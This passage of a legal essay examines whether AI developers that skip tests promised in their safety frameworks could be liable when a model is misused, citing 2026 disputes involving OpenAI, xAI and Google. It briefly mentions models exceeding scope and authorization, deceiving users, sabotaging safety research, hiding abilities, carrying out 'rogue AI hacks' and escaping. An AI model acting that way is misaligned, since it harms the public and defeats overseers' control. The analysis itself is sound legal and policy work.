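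It is harder to know what the developer would have done with a bad result. OpenAI made two different decisions in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had found that the model could hack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), apparently about the same model, reported that the company wanted additional safety measures first. Later that month, OpenAI held back another model, which CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identifies as GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

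So a bad result may stop a release or only lead to stronger filters. In the second case, the teacher would also have to show that the filters would have stopped this user. BP could have made a similar argument about its trailers.

Much of this could depend on the framework's wording. If the developer had promised not to release any model that failed the test, jurors could reasonably assume that it would have kept its promise. If it had promised only to "consider" the results, it could argue that it would have released the model anyway, although few companies would want to make that argument to a jury.

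Even a firm promise is not conclusive. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher also describes a framework in which xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, saying that the limit did not apply to coding models.

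Finally, the teacher must show that the release caused her injury. The developer's logs may show that the user attacked the plant with this model. The developer could reply that a rival's model, already on the market, would have worked equally well. That argument is strong if the rival's model was as capable and no better protected, but weak if the user had already tried it and failed.

The developer could also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under the modern approach, a third party's misuse does so only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A developer that promised to test for attacks on control systems can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Other public statements by the industry also suggest that such harm is foreseeable. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition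 Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five developers that November, quotes several of the developers' executives on the dangers of AI. But some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability undesirable or unworkable, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

OpenAI is already using a defence of this kind. A woman sued it over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which a victim's widow has asked the court to reject (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The developer in the teacher's case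 knew nothing about its user's plans, but she complains that it skipped a precaution against everyone who might have such plans.

Kierans and colleagues propose holding AI developers responsible for misuse, just as a nuclear operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that intruders cause. The proposal has some appeal, but it is weaker as a prediction of how the law will treat AI developers, because Congress built a special system of insurance and liability limits for nuclear accidents and has built nothing like it for AI.

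Each of these steps can be probable even when the whole chain is not. Suppose the test had an 80% chance of exposing the danger, a bad result had a 70% chance of leading to delay or better filters, and those had an 80% chance of stopping this attack. The chance of all three is about 45%, just short of "more likely than not". If the developer had firmly promised not to release the model after a bad result, and that raised the middle figure to 90%, the total would be about 58%. Jurors who considered each step separately might find for the teacher in both cases.

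California law may help the teacher with the missing evidence. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how. The law required a lifeguard or, if there was none, a warning sign, and the motel had provided neither. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The test that the developer skipped would likewise have produced the evidence that the teacher lacks.

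The same court left the burden of proof on the plaintiff in Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400 (2001). Unknown men had attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex, and she lost because she could not show that more guards would probably have stopped them. The teacher's case also involves a criminal, and she can still have the test run if the developer kept the model. If the developer had deleted it, she would have a much better argument for shifting the burden, as in Haft.

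### If the promise was vague

If the developer had promised only "appropriate cybersecurity testing" and had spent two days running an automated set of questions, the teacher could no longer show a clear breach. The presumption of negligence would then help her little.

A dispute from February 2026 shows how much can depend on wording even when a framework is fairly detailed. In its safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that the coding model of that name was its first launch to be treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, which meant "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was acting as a precaution. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding its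 abilities.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not comment on any investigation.

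A court could reasonably ask, as the Midas Project did, why OpenAI had not cleared up the wording before the release. In contract cases, judges often read unclear language against the party that wrote it. It is uncertain whether they would do the same with a framework, which is not a contract with the public. Judges also tend to be more cautious before imposing a penalty. If the wording was genuinely unclear, a company that followed a sensible reading was probably not careless. The admission about substitute tests is arguably more useful to a plaintiff, because it suggests that nobody could be sure the safeguards were unnecessary.

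The phrase "each major release" could cause similar trouble. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a puzzle benchmark. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the mode ran on a model Google had already evaluated, and then said Google had done additional evaluations and found the mode safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the mode had been running on a new model. If the teacher's developer had described its February model as an update, she would first have to prove that it was a major release.

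### If the victim was an employee

If the model had attacked the cooling system at the developer's own data centre and scalded a technician who worked there, workers' compensation would normally be her only remedy against the developer, even though the developer had violated its framework. California has a few narrow exceptions, but skipping a safety test is unlikely to fit them. A lawsuit against the developer would probably fail in New Jersey and Ohio too.

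The employee would again have a better chance in West Virginia, because Ryan's case also concerned an employee. She could argue that the developer deliberately skipped a test it had designed to find this danger. But she would also need a safety rule that specifically addressed the hazard in her job, and a law about catastrophic risks to the public is a poor match. If the developer had broken an OSHA rule on the cooling equipment, that rule would help her more.

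An operator at the water treatment plant could collect workers' compensation from the plant and also sue the developer, because the developer is not her employer. She could use the same evidence as the teacher. The developer would probably try to shift part of the blame to the plant, for example by showing that the plant had left its control system open to the internet.

### The disputes so far

OpenAI faced another accusation in September 2026. In May it had published a Frontier Governance Framework and promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing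 tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said that it was confident it complied, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

The missing tiers do not show that OpenAI skipped any tests. An unpublished tier may help an injured person's lawsuit no more than a refinery's failure to certify an inspection it had carried out. It would matter more if OpenAI's records showed that nobody had assessed loss of control for a model that later escaped and hurt someone.

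News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no court ruling on whether a developer broke its framework, or on what such a breach would prove in an injury case. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack comes fairly close to raising these questions. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and its claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking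 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A ruling for the state could establish that breaking internal safety policies makes a company's public assurances misleading. It probably would not help the teacher prove causation, because the state is seeking court orders, penalties and the return of profits, and does not have to show that a particular skipped test caused a particular person's burns.

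Some private suits allege conduct much like the invented developer's. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated the allegation that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. It also alleged that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally overruled the safety team. OpenAI released that model in 2024, before any state required a framework. Even if Lines proves these allegations, the case will concern OpenAI's voluntary testing plans, as Wright's case concerned a company's voluntary plans, and the court may never need to decide what a legally required framework adds.
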